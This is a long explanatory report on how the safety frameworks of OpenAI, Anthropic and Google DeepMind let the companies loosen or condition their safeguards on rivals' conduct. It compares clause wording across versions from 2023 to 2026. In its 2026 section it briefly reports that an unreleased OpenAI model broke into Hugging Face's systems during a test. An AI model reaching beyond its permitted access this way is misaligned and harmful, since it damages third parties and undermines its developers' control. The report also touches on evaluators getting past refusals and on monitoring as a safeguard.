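# When OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic may weaken AI safeguards because a rival has advanced

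## What is a competitor clause in an AI safety framework?

A safety framework is an AI company's policy stating which abilities would make its models dangerous, what protections a model with those abilities needs, and who in the company decides. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Nine other developers, including Meta, Microsoft and xAI, have published similar policies, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

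A competitor clause is any passage in an AI safety framework that makes the company's own protections depend on what other developers do. This report uses the term for convenience. OpenAI's clause appears under the heading "Marginal risk", and *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, calls Anthropic's earlier clause an "escape clause".

### The basic promise

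Under that promise, if a model reaches a capability threshold, meaning a stated level of dangerous ability, the company must have specified safeguards in place before it deploys the model or, at the most dangerous levels, before it develops the model further. Safeguards are measures that reduce the risk from a model: filters against misuse, monitoring, limits on access, and protection of the model's weights, which are the numbers it learned in training. A thief who copied the weights could run the model without any filter.

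Help with biological weapons is the standard example. Under version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the lower of two thresholds, High, if it gives a "novice" (anyone with a basic technical background in the field) enough help to create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI may not release such a model outside the company until it has safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, meaning thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model reaches the upper threshold, Critical, if it lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new agent, or if it can take a biological threat through the whole engineering or synthesis cycle with no human involved. OpenAI promises to halt further development at that point until it has specified adequate safeguards.

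OpenAI staff run automated tests on a version of the model that almost never refuses, so that the score reflects what an attacker who gets past the refusals could obtain. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a body of OpenAI leaders. If the group finds that the model has crossed a threshold, it also assesses a report on the safeguards, which covers how the harm could happen, the evidence that each safeguard works, and the remaining risk. OpenAI can argue that users cannot get the dangerous help out of the model, that monitors will stop those who do in time, or that only trustworthy people have access. The group then makes a recommendation, the chief executive or a delegate decides, and the board can reverse the decision.

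The other two companies made similar promises. In the first version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, from May 2024, Google DeepMind promised to pause deployment or development, or add further checks, if a model neared a threshold before the right safeguards were ready. Until February 2026, according to Williams and Freund, Anthropic was committed to pausing if it could not put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level.

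OpenAI compares the help a model gives a would-be attacker with the tools available in 2021, and version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses a baseline without generative AI for misuse. Because both baselines are fixed, a rival's release cannot bring a model back under the threshold. It can only affect the safeguards that the company must apply once a model has crossed the threshold. Competitor clauses apply to these safeguards.

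### Absolute and marginal risk

How much safeguarding is enough depends on whether one measures absolute or marginal risk. Absolute risk is the chance of severe harm from a model, or from all models together, whatever other developers are doing. Marginal risk is the risk that one developer's model adds to the risk already posed by other developers' models.

In a hypothetical case, company A has a model that can help a novice make a biological weapon, and only weak filters to prevent it. If no similar model exists, releasing A's model creates an 8 in 1,000 chance per year that somebody uses it for an attack. If company B has already released a similar model with no filters, the chance of an attack is already 10 in 1,000 per year. A's release then raises it only to 11 in 1,000, because most of the people who would have misused A's model can use B's. A's marginal risk, meaning the risk its release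 adds, has dropped from 8 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000, although A hasn't changed its model or its filters.

The two ways of counting can lead to opposite decisions. A company that tolerates a marginal risk of up to 5 in 1,000 may release only in the second case, while a company that limits absolute risk to 9 in 1,000 may release only in the first. A limit on absolute risk that a company says it will not exceed, whatever its rivals do, is a risk ceiling.

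The low marginal figure also depends on attackers being able to switch to B's model and on that model staying available. If A's model is more reliable, or B later adds filters, A's contribution goes back up. If ten more companies reason as A did and each adds 1 in 1,000, the total rises from 11 to 21 in 1,000, though each could truthfully say that its own share is small.

### Loosening clauses and competitor-contingent commitments

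A loosening clause is a competitor clause that permits weaker safeguards than the framework otherwise requires. For example, OpenAI writes in its plain-language summary, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), that if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". The strict safeguards apply by default, and the company may depart from them only after a trigger, meaning some event or finding about a rival.

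A competitor-contingent commitment is a duty that binds a company only if its rivals are in a stated position, such as being behind or having strong safeguards of their own. Until that condition is met, the company has committed to less. In version 2.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), for instance, Google DeepMind warned that its adoption of the protocols "may depend on" whether other organisations adopted similar ones.

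Anthropic has used both designs. Before 2026, Williams and Freund explain, it started from a high level of safeguards and could lower them if competitors were not adopting similar ones. Since version 3.0 of its framework, from February 2026, it starts from a lower level and will take on stronger safeguards only if other companies do or if it has a clear lead. If every rival is careless and close behind, a company could end up with much the same safeguards under either design. But if nobody at the company makes a finding about rivals, the strict safeguards stay in force under a loosening clause and never start under a contingent commitment.

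A contingent commitment can also lead a company to strengthen its safeguards. Anthropic now promises to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if it has strong evidence that they are more effective and the cost is comparable.

### Why the companies look at their rivals

The companies justify these clauses with a collective-action argument. The danger from advanced AI depends on all the leading developers, so a company that holds back alone bears all the disadvantages of its caution but may remove only a little of the danger. It may also lose ground to less careful developers, who then set the pace. Anthropic justified its 2026 rewrite mainly on the grounds that if it fell behind, it would lose its "ability to do safety research and advance the public benefit", as Williams and Freund quote it. OpenAI and Google DeepMind rely on the narrower point that one company's safeguards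 achieve less when others don't adopt them. OpenAI reasons that another developer's poorly protected model could raise the baseline risk and limit what OpenAI's own safeguards can achieve. Google DeepMind calls the safety of frontier systems a global public good and holds that some safeguards lose much of their social value unless developers apply them broadly.

The argument seems most persuasive for expensive protections that fail if even one developer goes without them. Security against the theft of model weights is the obvious example, since a state that wants a powerful model only has to steal from the least guarded company that has one. Level 4 on a security scale from the research organisation RAND aims to stop theft by state-level attackers, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind both treat it as a matter for the whole industry. Anthropic moved it into a list of industry-wide recommendations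 in 2026. Google DeepMind recommends it for models that can fully automate the work of its AI researchers, provided the whole field adopts it.

The case is weaker for other safeguards, partly because every developer can make the same argument at the same time. OpenAI acknowledges the danger of a "race to the bottom on safety" in its own clause. Williams and Freund accept that the collective-action problem is real, but add that a company with an escape clause has an incentive to argue that its marginal risk is small even when it isn't. They also question the premise that restraint by one company achieves nothing. They write that a pause by Anthropic would have been a credible signal that it took the risks seriously, and could have spurred action on the collective problem. How useful a lone pause would be therefore depends on how other developers and governments would respond, which no company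 has tested.

### The versions, and who wrote them

Of the three companies, only Anthropic had a competitor clause in its first framework, and Williams and Freund describe it as narrow, for an "extreme emergency". OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) allowed the company to deploy only models whose risk after safeguards was "medium" or lower, with no exception for a rival's advance. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each added a clause in the second version of their frameworks, ten weeks apart in early 2025.

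| Date | Framework and version | Competitor clause |
|---|---|---|
| 19 September 2023 | Responsible Scaling Policy 1.0 | Loosening, in an "extreme emergency" only |
| 18 December 2023 | Preparedness Framework (beta) | None |
| 17 May 2024 | Frontier Safety Framework 1.0 | None |
| 15 October 2024 | Responsible Scaling Policy 2.0 | Loosening, broader than in 1.0 |
| 4 February 2025 | Frontier Safety Framework 2.0 | Competitor-contingent; also loosening, for security levels |
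| 31 March 2025 | Responsible Scaling Policy 2.1 | Loosening; no change announced |
| 15 April 2025 | Preparedness Framework 2 | Loosening |
| 14 May 2025 | Responsible Scaling Policy 2.2 | Loosening; no change announced |
| 22 September 2025 | Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 | Loosening |
| 24 February 2026 | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0 | Competitor-contingent |
| 2 April 2026 | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.1 | Competitor-contingent; no change announced |
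| 17 April 2026 | Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 | Loosening |
| 29 April 2026 | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.2 | Competitor-contingent; no change announced |
| 26 May 2026 | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.3 | Competitor-contingent; no change announced |

The entries for Anthropic's versions 1.0, 2.0 and 3.0 follow Williams and Freund's account of the policy. None of Anthropic's change notes for the smaller revisions mentions the clause. Anthropic's list of versions, last updated on 26 May 2026, ends with 3.3, and Google DeepMind's ends with 3.1.

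Google DeepMind's entries are the hardest to classify because the company never put its clause under a separate heading. Version 2.0 made adoption of the protocols depend on others. It also allowed the company to adjust its recommended security levels if a model was no more capable than widely available ones that had caused no demonstrable severe harm. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) replaced the sentence about adoption with passages under which the weaker safeguards on other companies' public models count in favour of releasing Google's own. Version 3.1 keeps these passages.

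The companies wrote all of these documents themselves. Google DeepMind credits the first version of its framework to eight named staff members, working under leaders including its co-founders Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg. It also thanks METR for its expertise. Holden Karnofsky led the work on Anthropic's version 3.0. OpenAI names no individual authors. In the beta version, it made its Preparedness team responsible for maintaining the framework.

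All three frameworks began as voluntary policies, although lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have since built on them. The companies can and do amend them. Anthropic revised its policy seven times in under three years. Google DeepMind sends updates to its own corporate governance bodies for review. It issued version 3.1 without a press release, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by a member of GovAI. It marked the change by updating the announcement of version 3.0, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025). At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group reviews a proposed amendment and the chief executive or a delegate decides on it, though the board can reverse the decision. OpenAI uses the same process to decide whether a model's safeguards are good enough for release.

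## When may OpenAI weaken its safeguards because of a rival?

Until April 2025, OpenAI had no rule that let it weaken its safeguards because of a rival. Under the beta version of its framework, from December 2023, OpenAI could deploy a model only if its risk with safeguards in place was "medium" or lower, and could develop it further only if that risk was "high" or lower.

OpenAI rated risk as low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), persuasion, and model autonomy (the ability to act without human direction). Its staff were to run the same tests on a model with and without its mitigations. In one of the beta's examples, a newly trained model scores "high" on persuasion. OpenAI would hold the model back until mitigations lowered the score to "medium", and would tighten security to prevent theft by, for example, foreign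 disinformation groups.

In the beta's 27 pages, OpenAI mentions other developers only to credit those that had published similar policies and to encourage more to do so. It measured some risks against what people could already do. A model counted as "low" risk for weapons if it was about as useful as existing resources, and OpenAI gave textbooks and search engines as examples. The beta's sample tests compare OpenAI's model with a search engine, though "existing resources" could be stretched to include a rival's chatbot.

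A rival's advance could therefore affect the limits only if OpenAI rewrote them. Any team could propose new wording, with the evidence for and against it, and the company's leadership would decide whether to adopt it. In an update on its voluntary commitments from 7 February, OpenAI (2025) still gave both limits as current, but it replaced them less than ten weeks later.

### What replaced the old limits

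In version 2, OpenAI stopped scoring models after mitigation, a method it called "flawed", and switched to assessing how well each safeguard works. It also dropped the labels "low" and "medium", saying they "were not operationally involved" in its work. That explanation is odd, because "medium" had been the highest rating at which the beta allowed deployment.

The new test is whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which takes more judgement to apply than a score on a scale. What counts as sufficient could depend on what other developers have already released, which OpenAI addresses in a new section, 4.3, "Marginal risk". This addition is a bigger change than the change log suggests. The log presents it as a clarification of OpenAI's focus on marginal risk, but the beta's limits applied regardless of what other companies had done.

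### Which rivals and which models count

Section 4.3 applies when "another frontier AI model developer" has a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. One such developer is enough, and it doesn't have to be a commercial competitor, be ahead of OpenAI, or have many users. OpenAI doesn't define "frontier", so a state laboratory or a group that gives away its model weights could presumably count.

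The clause requires only that the other developer "develop or release" the model. Including development makes the clause considerably broader and its reasoning weaker. An unreleased model adds less to the existing risk than a public one because outside attackers can't use it unless they steal it, though it could still do harm if its developer lost control of it. OpenAI would also find it much harder to learn what an unreleased model can do and how its developer protects it.

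The rival's model must have High or Critical capability in one of the three areas that OpenAI now tracks: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches High in cybersecurity if, for example, it can automate a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. It reaches High in self-improvement if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. It isn't obvious how to apply the self-improvement threshold to another company's model, because it is defined by the effect on OpenAI's own staff.

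OpenAI would rate the rival's model itself. The change log refers to a system "we would assess as having High or Critical capability", so a rival couldn't change the rating by classifying its model differently. The quality of the rating would depend on OpenAI's access to the model. If the rival had published the weights, OpenAI could retrain the model to stop refusing and then test it much as it tests its own models. With a closed model, OpenAI would have to get past the refusals without access to the weights, or rely on what the rival had disclosed.

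The wording doesn't require the two models to be at the same level. A rival's High model in cybersecurity would satisfy this part of the clause even if OpenAI wanted to relax its safeguards on a Critical one. In most such cases, the condition on overall risk later in the section should prevent OpenAI from relaxing them, because the stronger model would give attackers abilities they can't get from the weaker one.

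"Comparable safeguards" is the vaguest part of the trigger. OpenAI compares the rival's protections with the ones it has "committed to" itself, but doesn't say how similar they must be. It has separate sets of safeguards against malicious users, against a misaligned model (one that causes harm on its own initiative) and against theft. A rival might match OpenAI on misuse but fall far behind on security, and OpenAI doesn't say whether that rival's safeguards would count as comparable. A fair comparison would also have to allow for different methods. OpenAI accepts in principle that limiting a model to trustworthy users can be an adequate safeguard, so if only vetted customers can use a rival's model, OpenAI could hardly treat it as unprotected just because it seldom refuses requests.

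### What OpenAI must do before it adjusts

OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" that the scenario has occurred. This rules out acting on a forecast that a rival will soon have such a model, and presumably on rumour too. But OpenAI sets no standard of proof, names no outside body to check the finding, and doesn't promise to publish its evidence.

After this confirmation, OpenAI "could adjust accordingly" the safeguards it requires, but it doesn't have to. "Accordingly" suggests a change in proportion to what the rival has done. OpenAI also limits the change to the capability area in question, so it couldn't cite a rival's dangerous biology model to relax its protections against cyberattacks.

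OpenAI must also assess that the adjustment "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". OpenAI makes this assessment itself and gives no figure for a meaningful increase. The baseline seems to be the risk after the rival has acted, so any danger the rival has already created would not count as an increase.

OpenAI must also publicly acknowledge that it is making the adjustment. A bare statement would be enough, because OpenAI doesn't promise to name the rival, list the safeguards it has relaxed or give advance notice.

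The last condition is that OpenAI's safeguards stay "more protective than the other AI developer", with information to validate the claim. The natural reading is that "the other AI developer" is the one whose conduct triggered the clause. Suppose protection is scored in whole numbers from 0 to 10. OpenAI requires 8, and rival A releases a dangerous model at 3. OpenAI may then go down to 4, if the other conditions allow. If A had adopted the same rule, it couldn't cite OpenAI's 4 as a reason to go lower, because it would have to stay above OpenAI. Two companies that both follow the rule therefore can't keep lowering their safeguards in response to each other. But if a newcomer, B, releases an equally dangerous model with no protection, a score of 0, OpenAI may compare itself with B and go down to 1.

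This condition offers some protection against the "race to the bottom" that OpenAI says it wants to avoid, but it only requires OpenAI to be more protective than whichever careless developer it cites. If that developer has almost no safeguards, the condition on overall risk has to provide nearly all the restraint. Safeguards also can't be ranked on a single scale. OpenAI might have better filters than the rival but worse security, and section 4.3 gives no way to decide which company is more protective.

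The duty to share information covers only this last claim, not the finding about the rival or the assessment of overall risk. OpenAI doesn't say who would receive the information, which could go to the public, a government or other developers. Elsewhere in the framework, it reserves the right to protect intellectual property or safety by redacting or summarising what it publishes about safeguards.

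### How the announcement differs

OpenAI also briefly described the clause, with four conditions, in its announcement on the day it published version 2, but the two texts differ slightly.

| Point | Section 4.3 | Announcement |
|---|---|---|
| What the rival does | Develops or releases a model | Releases a model |
| Which model | High or Critical capability in a tracked area | "High-risk system" |
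| What OpenAI must confirm | That the rival has done this without comparable safeguards | That the "risk landscape has actually changed" |
| What OpenAI may adjust | Safeguards in that capability area | "Our requirements" |
| Overall risk | No meaningful increase, by OpenAI's assessment | The same |
| Public statement | Acknowledge the adjustment | The same |
| Remaining safeguards | More protective than the other developer's | "More protective", with nobody named |
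| Supporting information | Share it to validate the claim of stronger safeguards | Not mentioned |

The framework is the governing document, and on some points it is the stricter of the two. It specifies which developer's safeguards OpenAI must exceed, requires OpenAI to share information, and limits any adjustment to one capability area.

The announcement, though, makes the trigger sound narrower than it is. It suggests that OpenAI can respond only to a release, but under section 4.3 OpenAI can also respond to a model that a rival has built and not released. The announcement also suggests that OpenAI must confirm that the risk in the world has changed, which is harder than showing that a rival has acted carelessly. In section 4.3, OpenAI writes only that such an action "could" raise the baseline risk.

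### How rivals affect ordinary safety reviews

A rival's release can also affect OpenAI's safeguards through section 4.2, which receives less attention than section 4.3. When the Safety Advisory Group reviews a model that has crossed a threshold, it considers the model's capability, its risks and the effectiveness of its safeguards. Section 4.2 adds "the baseline risk from other deployments". To estimate this, the group looks at other companies' deployed models that have crossed the thresholds, and at any public evidence of how those companies protect them.

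OpenAI doesn't say whether a high baseline should make approval easier or harder. Given section 4.3, it probably makes approval easier. If a rival's poorly protected model is already available, the risk that OpenAI's own model adds looks smaller, and the group may more readily find that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" it. A rival's release could then lead to weaker safeguards without OpenAI invoking section 4.3, so OpenAI would not have to acknowledge an adjustment, stay more protective than the rival or share supporting information.

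On a stricter reading, section 4.2 covers whether a set of safeguards meets the requirement, and only section 4.3 allows OpenAI to lower the requirement. I would find this more convincing if the requirement were a fixed standard, but it is itself a judgement about what is sufficient, so meeting it and lowering it are hard to distinguish in practice. The main protection is OpenAI's separate promise to publish the reasoning behind its decisions on major deployments. OpenAI ought to mention a rival's model there if it weighed heavily in the decision.

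### Who would make the decision

Section 4.3 uses "we" without specifying who at OpenAI would confirm the rival's conduct or assess the overall risk. Presumably, as usual, the Safety Advisory Group would recommend whether to relax any safeguards, and the chief executive or a delegate would decide.

The group has limited independence. Under version 2, OpenAI's leadership appoints its chair and appoints its members to one-year terms. The chair makes any final decisions the group needs. Leadership can also act without the group, which OpenAI writes has no ability to "filibuster". The strongest check is the board's Safety and Security Committee, which can demand reports and review decisions. The board can reverse a decision, but an adjustment can take effect without its approval.

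Two checks were firmer in the beta, where OpenAI promised that leadership would consult the board on appointments to the group and that qualified outsiders would audit its evaluations at intervals the group would set. In version 2, OpenAI promises outside testing of a model's capabilities only if it decides that a deployment warrants the testing, and only when such testing is "available and feasible". Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation on capabilities and safeguards, and can report a suspected breach of the framework. An employee who thought OpenAI had exaggerated a rival's carelessness could raise the matter inside the company.

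### The criticism in April 2025

Fortune (2025) reported that the announcement's sentence about rivals drew criticism almost immediately. The magazine's article *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) took the new policy to mean that OpenAI might release a model posing critical risk if a rival had already done so.

This reading has a basis in the text, since Section 4.3 covers Critical capability. But in version 2, "Critical" describes what a model can do before safeguards are applied, rather than the risk that remains after them, as it did before. The clause lets OpenAI reduce the safeguards on such a model under the stated conditions, but not release the model simply because a rival has released one.

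OpenAI also had little to reduce at the Critical level in April 2025. It had not yet specified what safeguards a Critical model would need, and had promised to halt development of any such model until it did. The text leaves open whether OpenAI could use section 4.3 to set a lower Critical standard from the start and so end the halt sooner.

Another objection is to the standard that the clause would loosen. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, Zach Stein-Perlman called the High standard "super vague" and found it very unclear how much assurance would suffice for the safeguards against misuse. He also thought OpenAI's security principles were too general to judge the level of security from. If he is right, section 4.3 has the same problem, because outsiders who don't know what OpenAI normally requires can't tell when it has departed from the requirement or whether a rival's safeguards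 are comparable.

OpenAI's best answer is that, for each deployment, its staff must choose how to measure each safeguard's effectiveness and set a threshold that the safeguard has to meet. An appendix to the framework gives examples, such as how much effort experts need to get past the refusals, or how long OpenAI takes to close a known loophole, but OpenAI describes these as illustrative and not as a checklist. The thresholds would give the company something definite to compare an adjustment with, but they would help outsiders only if OpenAI published them.

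Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected most strongly to the removal of persuasion, which the beta version had rated alongside weapons and cyberattacks. He also argued that defending only against dangers one can describe in detail is doomed to fail, especially where a model might copy itself and spread. OpenAI had already explained in the framework that persuasion doesn't fit its definition of severe harm, and that many of the challenges persuasion raises need system-wide or societal solutions. OpenAI continues to restrict political uses of its products and to investigate influence operations.

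This dispute affects how much section 4.3 covers, even though the dispute isn't about rivals. The section's conditions apply only to the three tracked areas, so OpenAI can relax its measures against manipulation without confirming anything about a rival or making the public acknowledgement the section would require. Much the same is true of self-replication. OpenAI moved it to a list of capabilities for further research, but promises to track it fully if a model proves capable of it.

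### The rewrite announced in 2026

Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework was still in use in May 2026. When OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit new laws, it wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

Three months later OpenAI said it was rewriting the document. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 18 August that the company thought the framework, most of which dates to December 2023, no longer fitted the systems it was building. OpenAI made the decision because it had found that Astra, a model it was preparing for release, might have reached the Critical threshold in cybersecurity, and because another of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models,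 during a test.

Both events concern OpenAI's own models, and the changes it described at the time would make protection stricter. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published the same day, set out plans to strengthen monitoring, alignment work and the security of its research systems. Chief scientist Jakub Pachocki also spoke of an urgent need to prepare for similar developments outside OpenAI, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. That could be a reason to keep a clause about rivals, or to replace it with commitments to act jointly with them.

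On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was the company's first model to meet the Critical threshold. OpenAI had written in version 2 of its framework that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that threshold, but it designated Astra under the existing framework and linked to the April 2025 announcement. *Path to Astra* also covers the safeguards that Critical capabilities require. Section 4.3 therefore matters more in practice than it did in 2025, because OpenAI now has Critical safeguards in cybersecurity that it could in principle relax if a rival built a similar model and protected it poorly.

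As of late November 2026, version 2 appears to be the latest published version of the framework, and its section 4.3 the latest published wording of the clause. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes new procedures, including safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for its intended use. A model must now pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by OpenAI's employees, and another before release to outside users. The Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, under the oversight of the Safety and Security Committee, which now belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Whether the clause will survive the rewrite of the framework is unconfirmed.

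## What did Anthropic's policy allow from 2023 to 2025?

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, let the company loosen its safeguards because of what another developer was doing, but only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state being about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024 Anthropic made this condition much easier to meet. It could now loosen its safeguards if another developer had reached, or was about to reach, a dangerous capability without equivalent safeguards, and this posed a serious risk. Anthropic kept that wording until February 2026.

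### The emergency clause of 2023

Anthropic built version 1.0 of its policy around AI Safety Levels (ASLs), a scale loosely modelled on the US government's biosafety levels for dangerous biological materials. It placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at ASL-2, which called for mostly standard precautions. ASL-3 was for models that substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to replicate on their own. Before training such a model, Anthropic had to be able to secure the model's weights well enough that criminals and other non-state thieves were unlikely to steal them. It could deploy the model only after world-class experts had tried and failed to get seriously dangerous help from it. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford to pause if it couldn't meet these requirements in time.

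The exception is in the policy's section on amendments. Anthropic expected most amendments to be small, but in an "extreme emergency" it "could envisage a substantial loosening of these restrictions". In its example, a "clearly bad actor (such as a rogue state)" is scaling up its AI so recklessly that it will probably cause an imminent global catastrophe unless stopped. AI must also be helpful in the defence. Anthropic would therefore be loosening its restrictions to counter the threat, not merely because they had stopped achieving much.

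The clause was open to interpretation. Anthropic introduced its example with "such as", so other emergencies could qualify. It defined a catastrophe as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but didn't say how much worse a global catastrophe would be. "These restrictions" could mean everything in the policy, including the duties to test models and to pause.

However, Anthropic would loosen its restrictions only in consultation with governmental authorities, and would publicly present the "compelling case" for doing so as far as possible. The provision's place in the policy suggests that the loosening would be an amendment. If so, the board would have to approve it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body.

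In a footnote on how it assigns models to levels, Anthropic said a model could move down from ASL-3 to ASL-2 if defences improved or dangerous information became easier to find. But it would not count information that had become available through other companies' language models, because it wanted to avoid a "race to the bottom". It added that a catastrophic risk from other companies' models would not make such a risk from its own models acceptable.

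### What changed in October 2024

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) has no such statement, and a new clause about competitors, in footnote 18 to the rule on how Anthropic changes the policy, comes close to reversing it. The clause applies if another developer passes a capability threshold, or is "on track to imminently pass" one, without equivalent safeguards, and so creates a serious risk. Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", the protections it had assigned to each threshold, in response.

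| Point | Version 1.0, September 2023 | Version 2.0, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| The other actor | "A clearly bad actor (such as a rogue state)" | "Another actor in the frontier AI ecosystem" |
| Its conduct | Reckless scaling | Passing a threshold, or being about to, without equivalent safeguards |
| The danger | "Imminent global catastrophe" | "A serious risk for the world" |
| Reason for loosening | AI would help in the defence | Anthropic would add little to the risk |
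| What Anthropic may loosen | "These restrictions" | The Required Safeguards |
| Role of government | Anthropic consults authorities about the loosening | Anthropic urges the US government to regulate |
| What Anthropic must say | The case for loosening, publicly as far as possible | The overall level of risk from AI, including its own |

Version 2.0 made the exception depend on the other developer's capabilities and safeguards rather than its motives, and this change probably matters most in practice. Suppose a reputable US company released a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon, with filters that were easy to get around. Under version 1.0, Anthropic could hardly have called that company a clearly bad actor, and it had promised not to treat other companies' models as an excuse. Under version 2.0, the release could be enough for Anthropic to weaken its own safeguards, provided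 it judged the risk to the world serious.

Both versions use the word "imminent", but the 2023 version applied it to the catastrophe. In 2024 it was enough that a rival would soon pass a threshold, which could happen years before any disaster or without one following. The danger also had to be likely in the 2023 example, while the 2024 phrase "serious risk" could cover a small chance of something terrible.

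Anthropic's reason for loosening safeguards also changed, from defence to marginal risk. In footnote 18, Anthropic argues that "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". Anthropic treats this as a consequence of the scenario, not a condition to check, but it wouldn't always be true. In the earlier example of companies A and B, A's release added only 1 in 1,000 to the yearly chance of an attack because attackers could already use B's model. If B were still training its model, A's release would add the full 8 in 1,000 until B caught up. A's release would also add the full amount if B had a dangerous model but kept it to itself. The argument is therefore weakest when Anthropic responds to a developer that has not yet passed the threshold, which the footnote allows.

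Version 2.0 replaced consulting government with lobbying it. Version 1.0 gave no government a veto, but officials would at least have heard about the plan and could have objected. Under version 2.0, Anthropic could lower its safeguards without consulting any government, as long as it "invest[ed] significantly" in making the case for US regulation. Lobbying addresses the collective problem more directly than consultation, since regulation could also bind the careless rival. But Anthropic would lower its safeguards immediately, and regulation might come much later or not at all.

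Anthropic no longer had to present the case for its decision publicly, but it did have to acknowledge how much risk AI systems, including its own, posed overall. That would be uncomfortable for a company to admit, particularly because the regulation it would be asking for was meant to reduce the risk "to acceptable levels", which implies that the risk would be above those levels at the time. Anthropic didn't specify in the footnote who would receive this acknowledgement, but presumably it meant the public.

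Version 2.0 was narrower in one respect, because its footnote allowed Anthropic to lower the safeguards but not to skip the testing that shows whether a model needs them. However, the footnote set no limit on how far Anthropic could lower them and didn't confine the change to the kind of danger the rival had created. It also didn't commit Anthropic to staying more protective than the developer it was responding to.

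### Did Anthropic have to confirm the rival's position?

Unlike OpenAI's later clause, Version 2.0 did not require Anthropic to confirm what a rival had done. Version 1.0 did not explicitly require this either, but Anthropic would have struggled to consult governments and make a "compelling case" in public without some evidence.

Anthropic would find it hard to get good evidence about a competitor's model. It decides whether a model passes the weapons threshold by comparing what people with funding, up to a year and no specialist training could do with full access to the model and what they could do with the online resources of 2023. Like OpenAI, it would rarely be able to test a competitor's model without the refusals that hide dangerous abilities. Outsiders couldn't easily check its conclusion, because Anthropic treats its list of the specific weapons capabilities it is concerned about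 as sensitive. It planned to share the list with organisations such as government AI safety institutes.

It is also hard for outsiders to establish whether the rival's safeguards are "equivalent", because most of the relevant facts are private. For example, Anthropic expected to need roughly 5–10% of its employees working on security or closely related matters to meet its own ASL-3 security standard, and it planned independent tests by expert attackers. A competitor might publish a general description of its security, but that wouldn't show whether the protections work.

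If Anthropic's tests can't show that one of its own models is far enough below a threshold, the company acts as though the model has passed the threshold. This is cautious, because doubt leads to stronger safeguards. But nothing in the policy prevents Anthropic from treating rivals' models the same way, and doubt about those models would then become a reason to weaken its own safeguards.

Version 2.0 does have a procedure for amendments. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy, propose a change, and the board approves it in consultation with the Trust. Anthropic also promised to update the public version of the policy before any change takes effect. If it lowered its safeguards by amending the policy, outsiders would therefore see the new requirements in advance, though not necessarily the evidence about the rival.

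The procedure was only a limited check on the decision. The Responsible Scaling Officer or the chief executive would resolve any unintentional ambiguity in the policy, so the people proposing to lower the safeguards could also decide what "serious risk" meant. Anthropic planned to commission an outside review about once a year, but only of whether it had followed its procedures. The reviewer could confirm the board's approval of a change without checking whether Anthropic was right about the rival.

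### Rivals' models in the ordinary safeguards test

A rival's release could also have made Anthropic's normal safeguard requirements easier to meet. In version 2.0, the company had to show, by having experts try to misuse a model, that attackers were highly unlikely to consistently get information that greatly increased their ability to cause catastrophic harm "relative to other available tools". The equivalent test in version 1.0 didn't mention other tools.

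Anthropic didn't define the phrase, which could easily include a competitor's chatbot. If it did, an answer that would have failed the test one month might pass the next because a rival had released a model that gave the same answer. As with OpenAI's ordinary reviews, this could happen without Anthropic using its competitor clause, so the duties in footnote 18 wouldn't apply.

One can reasonably argue for a stricter reading. In a note on the weapons threshold, Anthropic says the policy "aims to measure risk relative to the world in 2023". If that also applies to the misuse tests, "other available tools" means tools available in 2023, which excludes later models. But the note concerns how dangerous a model is before safeguards, and Anthropic did not repeat the date in the misuse tests themselves.

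### Versions 2.1 and 2.2

Anthropic kept the clause word for word in version 2.1 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), where it became footnote 17. Version 2.2 (2025) has the same footnote, numbered the same way, and the same process for approving changes.

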